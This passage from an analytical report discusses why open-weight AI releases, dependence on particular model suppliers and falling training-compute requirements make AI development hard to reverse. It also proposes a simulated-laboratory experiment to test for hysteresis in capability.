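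### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights other people have downloaded. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it. On average, ten copies would remain, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. One copy is enough to make more. Open release is therefore hard to reverse, but this is not hysteresis, because the world does not return to having no copies after a small disturbance.

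The release also moves abilities out of the leading companies' control fairly soon after they appear. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In a November 2026 report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party state that users can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

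In their foreword, the two Republican chairmen warn that removing foreign technology after it has spread takes years and costs billions of dollars. They cite network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the warning of several years was about the AI models themselves, but the chairmen write that replacing copies of those "can take months of work". They add that copies are much harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. Removing all of them could therefore take years even if each replacement took months.

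IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports DoorDash's estimate that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. Airbnb uses Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and runs them on servers in the United States. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer, so no supplier could end the service.

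Entrenchment of this kind can produce a real hysteresis loop, but in the choice of supplier rather than in capability. Suppose switching models costs a firm $600,000 and the firm plans a year ahead. It will switch only if the other model saves it more than $50,000 a month, and it will switch back only if the old model becomes cheaper by more than $50,000 a month. When the price difference is smaller than that, the firm keeps whichever model it has. The control parameter is the difference in price, and the best models are equally capable throughout.

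Falling compute requirements also make reversal harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments that cap training compute would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improve. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, compute caps would become unworkable. If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold a year, a model that needs 1,000 times the cap today would no longer exceed it after three years. Slowing research into more efficient training would delay that point, but nobody can make a published method secret again.

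### An experiment with rising and falling budgets

Experimenters could test the development process with small simulated laboratories. Each would have the same fixed-weight AI agent, a compute budget, and a stock of code, notes and training data. In every generation, the agent would train a small model from random weights, and that model would help produce the next generation's data. The experimenters would delete a random 30 per cent of the stock each generation to imitate staff turnover and ageing data, and the agent would have to use some of the compute budget to replace it.

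The experimenters would raise the budget in steps, hold it at each level until results stopped changing, and then lower it through the same levels. They would count only newly trained models, since older ones could have stored the ability. They would also deny the agents access to outside research and repeat the whole cycle to check for improved methods, which would make the ability return at a lower budget the second time. If there were a loop, the ability would appear at a higher budget than the one at which it vanished, for example 6 units and 3 units, in both cycles. At 4 or 5 units, laboratories that started with rich stocks should stay capable while those with poor stocks stay weak, and each group should recover from small losses of data.

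Going up through seven budget levels and back down takes 13 steps. With six generations at each step and 20 laboratories, each cycle would need 1,560 training runs, which is feasible for small models. The main weakness is that the agent might already be able to rebuild a lost stock from nothing. Every laboratory would then recover, and the experiment would show no hysteresis loop even if one exists in real companies. Weaker agents would reduce this problem but might never get the laboratories to the upper state.

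No such experiment appears to have been published. The simulated version needs agents that can carry out research without help over many generations, and such agents are recent. A real developer could hardly run the experiment on itself, because at four months per generation one cycle would take 26 years, during which its rivals would keep improving and its staff could leave to join them. Past records cannot replace the experiment because they cover hardly any periods of falling resources. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
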